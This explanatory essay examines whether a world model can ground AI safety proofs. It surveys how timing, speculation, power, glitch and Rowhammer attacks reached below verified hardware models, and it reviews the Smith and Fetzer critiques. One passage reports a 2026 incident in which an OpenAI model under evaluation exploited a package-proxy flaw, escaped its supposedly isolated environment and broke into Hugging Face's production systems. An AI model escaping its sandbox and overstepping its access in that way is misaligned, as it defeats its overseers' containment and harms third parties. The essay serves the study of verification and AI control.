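# Whether a World Model Can End the Regress of Physical Levels Beneath an AI Safety Proof

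## What a safety proof assumes about the physical world

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or machine has a stated property. Chip makers use it to check processor designs, and programmers have used it on cryptographic code and even on a whole operating-system kernel, seL4 (a kernel is the program that controls a computer's memory and devices for all the others). A proof covers every case that the mathematical description of the system allows, while a test covers only the cases somebody ran, so some AI researchers want proofs for AI systems that could do serious harm. But a proof applies only to the description, and attackers have repeatedly broken systems through physical effects that the description left out, such as the time a calculation takes. Critics doubt that adding more physical detail will ever stop such attacks.

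### The three parts of guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which anyone can audit, showing that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. One example in the paper is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each sequence, the system must establish that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

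A safety proof needs a world model because harm depends on what happens after an output leaves the machine. Without one, a verifier can only check how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs, which isn't enough to tell whether a DNA sequence is dangerous. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, co-author Nora Ammann advised thinking of the world model as separate from the AI. The AI can remain an opaque neural network as long as people can trust the world model that the verifier uses to check the AI's outputs.

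Formally, a specification ψ takes a policy π (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and a world model m, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. The guarantee can therefore be either an absolute proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Because the physical world is not an input to ψ, the certificate establishes only that the policy satisfies the specification in m.

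Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) stated the ambition more strongly in *Provably safe systems*. They proposed hardware that would run only code carrying a proof of compliance, compared its guarantees to immutable laws of physics, and argued that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. That argument holds for the system the theorem describes, but whether it applies to the actual chip depends on how accurately someone has described the chip.

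### The premise that the proof leaves open

Suppose an engineer wants to show that a robot arm never enters the space where a person stands. Let R be the set of positions the real arm can reach, M the set the arm in the model can reach, and U the set of unsafe positions. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the standard check, which is to compute M, or a set that contains it, and show that the computed set does not overlap U. To conclude that R does not overlap U either, the engineer also needs the premise R ⊆ M, which means that the arm in the model can reach every position the real arm can.

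A model with this property is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. Control engineers call this relation conformance, and *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) treats it as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from a model to the real system. It is necessary because, if the real arm can reach even one position outside M, a specification that forbids only that position holds in the model but fails for the real arm. According to the same paper, engineers can check conformance only for the samples they have and cannot prove it in general.

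Ordinary models do not meet the condition. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that engineers fit these models to minimise average prediction error, so they describe a system well on average but don't limit how far it can deviate from their predictions. The researchers keep the usual equations and add the smallest sets of possible disturbances that let the model cover every measured trajectory. They also derive a bound on the probability that the enlarged model fails to cover an unmeasured trajectory. This bound is useful evidence for R ⊆ M, but it applies to new trajectories that arise in the same way as the measured ones, and an attacker is likely to look for conditions that the measurements never sampled.

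Dalrymple and colleagues address this premise by requiring the world model to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them. The model's builder must meet this requirement, because the verifier works inside the model and cannot establish that it holds. The requirement is also hard to state. Lützow and colleagues assume that the model and the real system share the same states, inputs and outputs. If the model has no variable for temperature, a comparison of the model with the real system omits the machine's heat, and there is no way to express within the model whether it covers every real temperature.

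### One computer, described six times

A level of description is a vocabulary of states and events for modeling a system. The levels in a computer are unusually well separated because engineers designed each one so that people working above it could ignore the levels below.

| Level | States and steps | What the description drops |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Variables and their values; one statement at a time | Where data sit in memory, how the compiler translates each statement |
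| Instruction set | Registers and memory; one machine instruction at a time | How long an instruction takes, caches, the processor's guesses about what comes next |
| Microarchitecture | The above plus caches, predictors and pipeline stages; one clock cycle at a time | Power drawn, signal delays within a cycle |
| Circuit | Gates and wires that carry 0 or 1 | Intermediate voltages, disturbance between neighbouring parts, variation between one chip and the next |
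| Device physics | Charge, current and temperature in transistors and memory cells | Everything outside the chip |
| Surroundings | Power supply, casing, room, instruments, people with access | The rest of the world |

A proof about the chip assumes things about the chip's surroundings, just as it does about the physical levels beneath the chip.

An instruction set can omit physical behavior that leaks information, such as how long an instruction takes. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) models a toy instruction set in which dividing one register by another is a single step that puts the quotient in a third register and has no other effect. It then describes a simple processor that implements this instruction set. The processor's division unit takes 32 clock cycles, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The processor is correct by the usual definition, which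 requires only that its registers and memory pass through the states the instruction set prescribes. But anyone who can time a division learns whether the divisor was 0 or 1.

An instruction set deliberately leaves hardware designers free to reorder, predict and store results for speed, as long as registers and memory end up as if the instructions had run one after another (*Granite*, 2026). Lower-level descriptions restore some of the missing detail. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that clocked and gate-level descriptions of hardware define states and interfaces precisely, but still do not cover analogue effects, manufacturing variation, power or temperature unless somebody adds further models. Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in one row of memory cells by repeatedly accessing a neighbouring row, exploits an effect of this kind.

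In practice, the descent through physical levels often stops early because manufacturers of commercial processors keep their designs secret, so outside researchers cannot specify the microarchitecture, let alone prove things about it. The proofs about timing that Reineke surveys mostly concern small open-source processors, and he expects the methods to need further algorithmic improvement before they can handle complex commercial ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists chains of verification from the hardware upward as a direction for research, which seems a fair description of their current status.

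### Noninterference and side channels

The gap between levels matters most for secrets. Consider a program that compares a guessed password with the stored one, letter by letter:

```
for each position i:  if guess[i] ≠ secret[i], return "reject"
return "accept"
```

The program is correct in that it accepts the right password and rejects all others. It stops checking at the first wrong letter. If the guess is "maple", the program makes three comparisons when the secret is "mango" and one when the secret is "river". Both runs end in "reject", but the first takes longer.

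An attacker who sees only whether the program accepts a guess faces about 209 billion possibilities for a password of eight lower-case letters. An attacker who can also time the program precisely enough can try the 26 letters in the first position, keep the one that makes the program run longer, and move on to the next position, which takes at most 208 guesses in total.

The property that the program lacks is noninterference: what an observer sees does not depend on the secret. Reineke defines it relative to an attacker, whom he represents as a function ATK from the states of the machine to what the attacker can observe in each. A program is noninterferent if, for any two starting states σ and σ′ that differ only in secret data,

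ATK(run from σ) = ATK(run from σ′).

A password check must reveal whether the guess was right, so the condition applies here only to pairs of secrets that produce the same verdict. The program passes if ATK returns only the verdict, but fails if ATK also returns the duration. The code and the logic of the proof are the same in both cases.

A side channel is a physical quantity that carries information the verified model does not represent. *Rosita* (2019) traces the idea to work by the cryptographer Paul Kocher and lists the channels exploited since: timing, power consumption, electromagnetic emissions, shared components inside the processor, sound, and light. A model can include any of these, but *SoK* (2021), a survey of tools for designing hardware and software with side channels in mind, observes that a model of leakage has to abstract from the physical source and so misses some of the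 leakage. Such models can also contain errors. HACL\*, a cryptographic library with machine-checked proofs, assumes that multiplying two integers always takes the same time, but *Granite* notes that on some ARM and i386 processors it may not.

Over-approximation needs more care here than it did with the robot arm. A model might allow the password check to take anywhere from one to ten microseconds, whatever the secret. This model covers everything the real program does, but the real program still takes one microsecond for "river" and three for "mango". Covering all behaviours is therefore enough to show that a system never reaches a bad state, but not that an outside observer can't tell two secrets apart.

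Proving noninterference requires over-approximating what leaks, as the leakage contracts that Reineke describes do. A contract lists what an observer may learn from each instruction. It is sound for a processor if any two runs that the attacker can tell apart also differ in what the contract exposes. For the toy processor, a contract that exposes the entire divisor is sound, and it exposes more than the attacker learns, which is only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. If a program keeps its secrets out of the divisor and its exposed values never depend on them, it is noninterferent on that processor against that attacker.

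### The regress

The attacker is still part of the description. Someone who measures power instead of time calls for a new ATK, a new contract and a model one level further down. Generalised, this becomes an argument against any safety proof about a physical machine:

1. A proof establishes that a property holds in a model of the machine.
2. Every such model omits a lower level of description through which the property can fail.
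3. An adversary can find and use what the model omits.
4. Modelling the omitted level produces another model, to which premises 1 to 3 apply again.

The conclusion is that no proof, at whatever depth, guarantees the property of the machine itself.

Krentsel and colleagues make a similar argument from software engineering. They write that a proof cannot show that its model contains every relevant condition, and that a larger model only shifts the question to whether the larger model is faithful. They restrict the claim to open and changing environments, where new conditions can appear after the proof is complete.

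Premise 1 is hardly in dispute. Premise 2 is trivial if it means only that every model leaves something out, such as the colour of the casing. The argument needs the stronger form given here, that the omitted level always matters to the property, and this is far from obvious. Premise 3 moves from a gap in a description to a failure of a machine. An adversary may be able to produce on demand an effect that would spoil a calculation by accident only once in a century. For guaranteed-safe AI, the adversary may be the AI itself. In July 2026, as Krentsel and colleagues recount, an OpenAI model under evaluation exploited an unknown flaw in the proxy through which its test environment fetched software packages, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators had assumed that the environment was isolated. The flaw was in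 software and no proof was involved, so the case is not evidence about physics, but it does suggest that an AI system can search for what the people overseeing it left out.

### What it would take to close it

Closing the regress means giving a good reason to stop at some model. The term covers three different achievements, and it is easy to mistake a defence of one for a defence of another.

An exact model contradicts premise 2 because it removes the lower level. Krentsel and colleagues grant that a model can be exact in a bounded case, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are 65,536 pairs of inputs and the rules of Boolean logic are fixed, so the model omits nothing relevant if the only requirement is correct addition under those rules. Considering timing, power, heat or faults would reopen the question of whether the model is exact. Dalrymple and colleagues defend a more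 ambitious version, a world model based on fundamental physics, arguing that current theories appear completely accurate within certain domains.

A sound bound leaves out the details of the lower level but allows for everything that level could do. Examples are the contract that exposes the whole divisor and a model of the robot arm with generous margins. Here premise 2 may be true in its weak form, because detail is missing, but premise 3 fails, because the adversary can use that detail only in ways the proof has already allowed for. Such bounds are loose, and one that allows for too much may rule out every useful action along with the dangerous ones. Somebody must still justify the claim that the bound covers the real machine.

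Settling for a small enough risk means accepting that the model may be wrong and putting a number on how likely that is. In a simple version from Dalrymple and colleagues, if a policy is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, that lower bound is 99.9 per cent over a thousand steps and about 37 per cent over a million. This approach is compatible with all four premises and rejects only the idea that a guarantee short of certainty is worthless. But the value of ε has to come from outside the proof, and how often the model failed in ordinary use is weak evidence of how often it will fail when something is searching for the steps where it does.

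## How attacks have reached below verified models

If the regress argument is right, each repair to a model will leave a lower level for attackers to use. Researchers have attacked computers through physical effects that models omit since the 1990s. For timing, power and memory, they have also published repairs and attacks on those repairs, so the prediction can be compared with thirty years of results.

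### Timing: from Kocher to the seL4 proof

In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys from RSA, Diffie–Hellman and other public-key systems by measuring how long the private calculation took. A common way to raise a number to a secret power is to go through the exponent bit by bit, squaring each time and multiplying once more if the bit is 1, so the total time depends on the key. Cryptographers had mostly analysed these systems as mathematical functions, facing an attacker who sees only messages and outputs. The mathematics was correct, but this description left out running time.

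Programmers responded with constant-time programming. Reineke gives three rules for its pre-2018 form: code must not branch on a secret, use a secret to choose a memory address, or pass a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its operands. A tool can check these rules without a model of the processor. One such tool, ct-verif, builds a program containing two copies of the original, starts them in states that differ only in secret data, and uses a solver to check whether the copies can ever differ in their branches, memory addresses, or operands that affect an instruction's duration.

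An operating system must stop one program from passing secrets to another, even when the two cooperate. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved that the seL4 kernel does this for information stored in the machine's memory and registers. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C and holds even if all the programs running on top are malicious and acting together. It builds on an earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, that the C code meets its specification. The researchers assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct, and they barred devices from accessing memory directly.

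They also excluded fine-grained timing, which their formal model does not represent, and argued that nobody could fully eliminate timing channels on commodity hardware. In *The last mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) tested defences against timing channels on seL4 across several processors. Defences that had been highly effective a couple of processor generations earlier were weaker on newer designs, which also introduced new channels. These results did not refute the seL4 theorem, because it does not cover attackers who use timing. The seL4 Foundation has since announced a confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, again under listed assumptions.

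### Spectre and the contracts that followed

Constant-time code relied on a further assumption, that timing depends only on the instructions a program is supposed to execute. The Spectre attacks, published in January 2018, showed that this was false for modern general-purpose processors. To avoid waiting, these processors guess which way a branch will go and run ahead. After a wrong guess they restore the registers and memory, but data fetched on the wrong path can leave traces in the cache that affect later timing. A program that correctly checks an index before reading an array can therefore leak a value stored beyond the array's end, although no correct execution reads that value.

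*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) added to the model the steps a processor runs after mispredicting a branch. Each contract specifies which steps count and what each one exposes. The constant-time version exposes the program's current position and the address of every read and write. It can count only the steps on the correct path, or also follow each mispredicted branch for a bounded number of steps. As with the toy processor's contract, a processor satisfies one of these contracts if any two runs that the attacker can tell apart also differ in what the contract exposes.

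A simple processor that executes instructions in order satisfies the correct-path contract, but one that speculates does not. If two starting states differ only in a value beyond the array's end, the correct path exposes the same addresses in both, but the attacker sees different cache contents. If the contract also covers mispredicted branches, it exposes addresses that differ between the two states, so it holds again. The programmer then has to keep secrets away from anything a mispredicted branch could reach. Guarnieri and colleagues proved these results for a simplified processor and an attacker who observes its caches, its predictors and part of the buffer that tracks unfinished instructions.

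Researchers have since checked contracts against actual designs. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) does so for hardware descriptions, and Reineke reports that the method has handled a small in-order processor and a simple out-of-order one. The designs of commercial chips are secret, so researchers test the chips instead, looking for two runs that are identical under the contract but that they can tell apart on the hardware. Researchers have found several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors this way. Intel and Arm now offer modes in which the time certain instructions take does not depend on their data. These modes still permit variation caused by speculation, and Reineke considers it an open problem to express them precisely as contracts.

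### Power that comes back as time

In the timing models just described, an attacker counts clock cycles. Hertzbleed, which Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues described in 2022, works because the length of a cycle can vary. Modern processors raise and lower their clock frequency to stay within limits on power and heat. The power they draw depends partly on the data, since changing a bit from 0 to 1 or back takes energy. Two runs with identical instructions and the same number of cycles can therefore take different amounts of real time. By timing a server's responses over a network, the researchers recovered keys from constant-time implementations of SIKE, then a candidate for encryption that quantum computers could not break.

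Designers of software defences had usually ignored power consumption, reasoning that an attacker would need instruments close to the machine to measure it. Hertzbleed showed that on processors that adjust their frequency to the load, differences in power consumption can become differences in running time, which an attacker can measure remotely. An operator can prevent most of this leakage by fixing the clock frequency, but this slows the machine down. The alternative is to add power consumption and the frequency-adjustment rules to the model.

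### Time protection: bringing hidden state into the proof

Work on seL4 shows what is needed to bring an omitted level into a proof. In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) proposed that operating systems separate programs in time as they already do in memory. Under this scheme, the operating system gives each program its own part of the large outer caches. Caches and predictors inside the processor core are too small to divide, so the system resets them whenever it switches programs. It then waits until a fixed moment before starting the next program, because the duration of the reset could carry information.

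Ordinary processors did not allow all of this. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors in Ge's tests had no instruction for resetting many of the elements inside the core, and that some of these could not be switched off either. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) therefore aimed at a proof for hardware that satisfies a new contract. Wistoff and colleagues supplied much of that hardware by giving an open-source processor an instruction that resets everything inside the core and then waits for a set time.

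In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) had to reason about caches without knowing the exact order of memory accesses, because manufacturers leave it unspecified and a complete model of it would be too complex for a proof. They instead used the set of all addresses a program might touch, and covered every possible sequence of accesses within that set. If the set stays inside the program's own partition, the sequence makes no difference to other programs. They proved that no secret reaches any hidden state that another program can observe, provided that the kernel specification keeps the programs' data apart while recording the touched addresses, and that the hardware meets the stated requirements.

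Formalising the design exposed a mistake in it. An earlier version loaded the kernel's shared data into the cache at each switch to put the cache in the same state every time. Buckley and colleagues found that no sequence of ordinary memory accesses can guarantee this without precise knowledge of how the cache replaces old entries. They also measured one channel directly and found that it carried 9.6 thousandths of a bit per use when two programs shared a copy of the kernel. With separate copies, the figure fell to 0.1 thousandths, which is what sampling error alone would produce.

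The hardware assumptions are still substantial:

- There is one core, which runs one program at a time.
- The reset instruction clears all the state inside the core, and the worst-case duration of the reset is known.
- The hardware keeps the cache partitions apart.
- Competition for shared connections and the state of the memory controller are out of scope.
- Temperature, power, electromagnetic emissions and sound are out of scope.

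Buckley and colleagues exclude the physical channels listed in the last item because exploiting them generally requires physical access or proximity. Hertzbleed weakens that reason for any processor whose frequency depends on its power consumption.

In September 2026, Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the time protection proof for seL4's abstract model was still in progress and that its extension to the C code was incomplete. The extension matters because code can leak a secret while meeting its specification. The team had originally planned to record the addresses the kernel touched as it ran, but switched to a fixed set of addresses because the first approach still left about 685 breakages in existing seL4 proofs after others had been repaired. Nobody has completed an information-flow proof that includes timing, thirteen years after the first information-flow proof,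 although the hardware it needs is now available as open source.

### Power: a theorem about wires and the signals that broke it

By 1999 Kocher and others had shown that the power a device draws can reveal its keys. In 2003 Ishai, Sahai and Wagner introduced the probing model, in which a circuit consists of gates joined by wires, each wire has a single value per clock cycle, and an attacker can read any *t* wires in a cycle. They showed how to transform any circuit so that these *t* readings reveal nothing about its secrets. The transformation increases the circuit's size by a factor that grows roughly with *t*².

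The method, called masking, splits each secret bit into random shares. For *t* = 1, a bit *a* becomes two bits a₀ and a₁, chosen so that a = a₀ ⊕ a₁, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Each share alone is a fair coin toss. To multiply *a* by another secret bit *b*, a masked gate takes the shares of both together with a fresh random bit *r*. A common design computes

c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ (a₀b₁ ⊕ r)  
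c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (a₁b₀ ⊕ r)

The random bit cancels when the two outputs are XORed, so c₀ ⊕ c₁ = ab. The distribution of each wire's value, taken alone, does not depend on *a* or *b*, so the gate is secure against one probe.

In a real circuit, signals arrive at slightly different times, and a gate's output may switch several times before it settles. Engineers call these extra switches glitches. Suppose that *r* arrives late and its wire still carries a 0. For a moment the first output is then

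a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ = a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b.

If the secret *b* is 0, this temporary value is always 0. If *b* is 1, the value is 1 half the time. Because switching takes energy, the average power consumption depends on *b*. In 2005 Mangard and colleagues showed that masked gates leak through glitches in this way, and they used power measurements to attack masked hardware for the AES cipher. The 2003 theorem remained true, but its model gave each wire one value per cycle, while wires in the real circuit took several.

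The robust probing model, which Faust and colleagues published in 2018, assumes a stronger attacker, whose probe on a wire reveals every input that could have affected that wire since the last register. A register is a component that holds its value steady for a clock cycle. In the example, a probe on c₀ reveals b₀ and b₁, and so the secret *b*. The designer can repair the gate by storing a₀b₁ ⊕ r and a₁b₀ ⊕ r in separate registers before the final step. A probe on c₀ then reveals only a₀, b₀ and a stored bit that *r* has made random. The robust model allows for signals arriving in any order within a cycle, so a later discovery about wire delays cannot break it.

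Masking proofs usually assume that each share leaks separately. De Cnudde, Ender and Moradi reported in 2018 that this is not quite true on programmable chips, because the parts of a circuit that process different shares influence one another electrically. The robust probing model can represent such coupling, but the number of wires that affect each other depends on the chip's layout, so the designer has to supply a bound from outside the proof. Formal methods have also been applied to whole processors. Reineke describes the verification of a power contract for Ibex, a small open-source core, but a person had to define how the processor's states correspond to those in the contract.

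### Memory: Rowhammer and its mitigations

Software depends on memory cells keeping their values until something writes to them, and the seL4 proof includes this in its assumption of correct hardware. In 2014 Kim and colleagues showed that the assumption was often false. Repeatedly opening one row of memory cells disturbs neighbouring rows electrically, an effect the assumption leaves out. This disturbance, known as Rowhammer, flipped bits in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, which came from three major manufacturers.

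Attackers can also cause this disturbance from a distance. *Thunderhammer* (Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work triggered Rowhammer through JavaScript in a browser and over networks, and it adds attacks from malicious devices connected through an expansion slot or a Thunderbolt port. The seL4 proof assumes that such devices cannot access memory directly, but many ordinary computers allow it.

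Manufacturers of DDR4, the memory standard that followed, added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours before any bits flip, but did not publish how the circuits choose the rows. In 2020 researchers found access patterns that defeated the protection in 13 of 42 modules, and by 2021 others had produced flips in all 40 modules they tested. An attack called Half-Double flipped bits two rows away from the heavily used row, where a defence that refreshes only the nearest rows gives no protection.

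The next standard, DDR5, at first seemed more resistant. According to *TFL* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, the first Rowhammer attack on DDR5 worked on only one of ten modules. Later analysis found that the cells themselves were no sturdier, and attributed the difficulty to more frequent refreshing, undocumented defences and the behaviour of the memory controller. The Phoenix attack of 2025 overcame these obstacles and produced bit flips in all 15 modules its developers tested, all made by SK Hynix.

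Changing the processor can also give only temporary protection. *ρHammer* (2025) reports that earlier methods produced no bit flips on two recent generations of Intel processors, whereas a new method averaged 995 flips a minute on one and 2,291 on the other. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin and colleagues flipped bits in the memory of a graphics card, the Nvidia A6000, and a single flip was enough to reduce an image classifier's accuracy from about 80 per cent to under 1 per cent.

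Counting how often each row opens is a more systematic defence, and the 2024 revision of the DDR5 standard provides for it. But a count doesn't include how long each row stays open. Keeping a row open for a long time causes a related disturbance, RowPress, which flips bits after far fewer openings, so a safe limit on openings has to account for duration too. The counters can also create a timing channel, because a program may detect the delay when a protective refresh begins. *Loaded Dice* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic defence, cites work on attacks of this kind. Omohundro describes the contest as a cat-and-mouse game that the attackers are winning, and proposes a formal electrodynamic model of memory chips as the remedy.

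Most of the defences that failed were undocumented heuristics with no published theorem relating them to a model of the disturbance, so their failures are limited evidence against proofs. Engineers misjudged which access patterns were dangerous, but a proven bound on the disturbance might still have held.

### Known physics and unexplained behaviour

All of these attacks relied on known physics. Variable execution times, caches and speculation are deliberate features of processors. Engineers knew that switching a transistor takes energy and that signals take time to travel along a wire long before anyone used either fact to find a key. Hertzbleed exploits the known way a processor's power use depends on the data it handles, together with a frequency control that manufacturers designed.

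Rowhammer comes closest to an exception. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) compared existing physical models of the effect with measurements on DDR4 chips, sampling 128 rows in each module. In the accepted account, defects in the silicon trap electrons while a neighbouring row is open and release them when it closes. Some of these electrons drift into the victim cell and turn a stored 1 into a 0. A row on the cell's other side can pull electrons away and turn a 0 into a 1. The best earlier simulation of hammering from both sides predicted only flips from 1 to 0. Real chips showed flips in both directions, and those from 0 to 1 needed significantly fewer row openings to start.

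Twelve years after the discovery of Rowhammer, the leading model was wrong about the direction of some bit flips. The researchers corrected it by representing the unequal distances between the victim cell and the two neighbouring wires, and the uneven distribution of the electron traps. Their simulations then matched the chips. Engineers already knew the laws governing electrons in silicon, but they lacked an accurate account of how those laws apply to a particular structure, with dimensions and defects that vary from chip to chip.

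The gap matters in practice because designers set the thresholds of Rowhammer defences from measurements. One convenient measurement is the share of bits that flip after many openings. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* found that, when rows on both sides are hammered, this share does not reliably predict the smallest number of openings that flips any bit. A defence's threshold has to be below that number, so a designer who relies on this share could accept every relevant law of physics and still choose an unsafe threshold.

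None of these attacks used unknown physics, but that is only modest evidence about future attackers. Most of the attackers were academic researchers with ordinary computers and laboratory instruments. They had no need to look for new forces, because they could more easily exploit behaviour that followed from known laws but that defenders had not modelled. An adversary with better equipment might search more widely.

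### How deep the chains go

When sorted by level of description, from the program to its surroundings, the main attacks do not show the ever deeper descent that the regress argument suggests.

| Attack | What the model assumed | What it omitted | Level where the omitted effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher's timing attack, 1996 | Attacker sees only inputs and outputs | Duration of the calculation | Microarchitecture |
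| Glitches, 2005 | Each wire has one value per cycle | Order in which signals arrive | Circuit |
| Rowhammer, 2014 | Cells keep their values | Disturbance from nearby rows | Device physics |
| Spectre, 2018 | Only the correct path matters | Traces of wrong guesses | Microarchitecture |
| Coupling between shares, 2018 | Each share leaks separately | Electrical influence between parts | Device physics |
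| Hertzbleed, 2022 | Counting cycles measures time | Effect of power on cycle length | Circuit |
| RowPress, 2023 | Counting openings measures disturbance | Time for which a row stays open | Device physics |

In nearly thirty years, the attacks have not gone below device physics, nor have they moved steadily downwards. Spectre came after Rowhammer but exploits a higher level. RowPress found a new quantity at the same level as Rowhammer. Hertzbleed carried an effect from the circuit back up to software, and the counters that protect memory created a new timing leak.

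The levels are therefore few, but each can produce many attacks. The small number of levels weakens the claim that every model has a further level beneath it that matters, at least for the machines in this record. It helps less with listing every dangerous behaviour at a single level, as the long series of Rowhammer patterns shows. New hardware also changes what the list must include. Cock and colleagues found that defences that worked on older processors were weaker on newer ones.

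The published attacks are also a biased sample, because researchers publish when an omitted effect breaks a system but seldom when it proves harmless. The cases therefore can't show how often omissions matter. They show that a proof may fail against a capable attacker if it leaves out timing, power or disturbance between memory cells, but not that every omission leads to such a failure.

The more durable repairs replaced a long list of possible behaviours with a shorter list of hardware requirements. Robust probing allows for signals arriving in any order, and time protection resets the whole core, so neither requires predicting what the attacker will do with those parts of the machine. The requirements include registers that hold their values and a reset that clears everything it should, and someone still has to establish that the manufactured chip meets them.

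## The case that no model ends the regress

The repairs that lasted still depend on a manufactured chip meeting a list of requirements. Critics of formal verification have argued since the 1980s that no proof can establish that a chip meets them, because a proof only relates one description to another. Their argument does not depend on any particular attack, so if it is sound, it applies equally to chips that nobody has broken yet and to world models that describe far more than a chip.

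### Smith on models and the world

On 5 October 1960 the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility the designers had not foreseen. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) asked whether a proof that the warning program was correct would have prevented the false alarm.

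Smith thought a model would not end the regress. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program also satisfies the specification, but engineers write both in terms of the same model. If a missile-warning system's model includes missiles but not the moon, the proof can be valid and the moon can still trigger a false alarm. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

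Smith's general argument starts from the fact that every model leaves things out, because a model that included everything would be too complex to use. A model of drug treatment might include the patient's weight and ignore the patient's taste in music. But a machine that injects a drug injects it into the whole patient, including everything the model ignored. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but he held that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world. Simulation cannot fill this gap, because programmers build the simulated world from the same kind of model.

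Smith separated this argument from the practical limits of his day. In 1985 researchers could verify programs of up to several hundred lines, while the proposed Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield, would have needed an estimated ten million. The seL4 proof has since raised the size limit, but it still assumes correct hardware, so it does not resolve the problem Smith raised about the relation between model and world.

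The Thule case shows only that a model can omit something important in the radar's surroundings, since the moon is not a lower level of the radar's circuits. Smith's discussion of the many ways a system can fail is closer to the regress of levels. A hospital's beams may hold, but its operating room door may be too narrow for a bed, or the building may stand in a forest that no patient can reach. A computer likewise has to be correct at every relevant level, and Smith wrote that nobody knows what all the relevant levels are. Ladkin (1996) discussed the Thule case in *Limiting Program Verification* and noted that some computer failures are so subtle that only experience reveals them.

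Smith also complained that a specification may fail to express what people want. He imagined a program that must find two numbers that multiply to a given number. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. This problem would remain even with a perfect world model, so it does not bear on whether the regress of levels ends.

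### Fetzer's objection and the replies

The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare wrote that anyone could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, objected that this confuses algorithms with programs running on machines. Deduction can settle what follows from an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a running program causes physical events, and people learn what causes what by observation, which always leaves some uncertainty. Fetzer concluded that verification could not provide a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance, even in theory.

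Many computer scientists were furious. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published the article, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field by claiming that it aimed at an absolute guarantee. More considered replies followed, and Barwise described several of them in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 article for mathematicians. Bevier, Young and another Smith argued that if researchers analyse a machine down to its logic gates, very little separates the mathematics from the hardware. They said that denying any relation between a physical AND gate and the corresponding Boolean function would make physical science impossible. They described verification as a science that aims at highly accurate prediction. Dobson and Randell held that a proof gives evidence that a program will run correctly by ruling out certain kinds of error, but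 that the claim that it will run correctly can only be falsified, never proven.

These replies defend the usefulness of verification but concede Fetzer's main point, that mathematics alone cannot guarantee what a device will do. Later defenders have often drawn the same line between the mathematics and the device, using different terms. Reiner Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, reserves "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for the artefact that creates signals on a device, and uses the distinction to reject a well-known claim that verification is impossible. Programs in his sense can be verified, but a safety guarantee for an AI also has to hold for the code.

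Barwise, a logician, thought Fetzer's critics had backed away from mathematics too quickly. In his account, a theorem about a model tells us about the world if the model fits the world closely enough. We usually can't prove that it does, but we can have good evidence, especially when people built the thing they are modelling. He considered the models of computers used in verification better than most, so he saw no more reason to doubt a verified program than any other result of applied mathematics, unless computers posed some special problem. The possible problem he found in Fetzer's article was that programs cause the processes they describe, and this did not trouble him.

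Security poses a more serious problem for his account. Barwise argued that if the world is "continuous enough", axioms that are nearly true lead to conclusions that are nearly true. This holds for many engineering properties. If an engineer overestimates a beam's strength by one per cent, the beam will carry about one per cent less than expected. But it doesn't hold for noninterference. If a model of the password check described earlier is wrong by a microsecond per comparison, an attacker may be able to recover the entire password. Barwise also required the model to fit only in normal circumstances, and an attacker has an incentive to create abnormal ones.

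### From programs to AI in the world

Guaranteed-safe AI reopened this dispute because its proofs are meant to cover an AI's effects on the world as well as its code. Critics replied that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive what a deployed machine will do. On this view, a proof can at best cover a rough approximation of the machine's behaviour over a short period.

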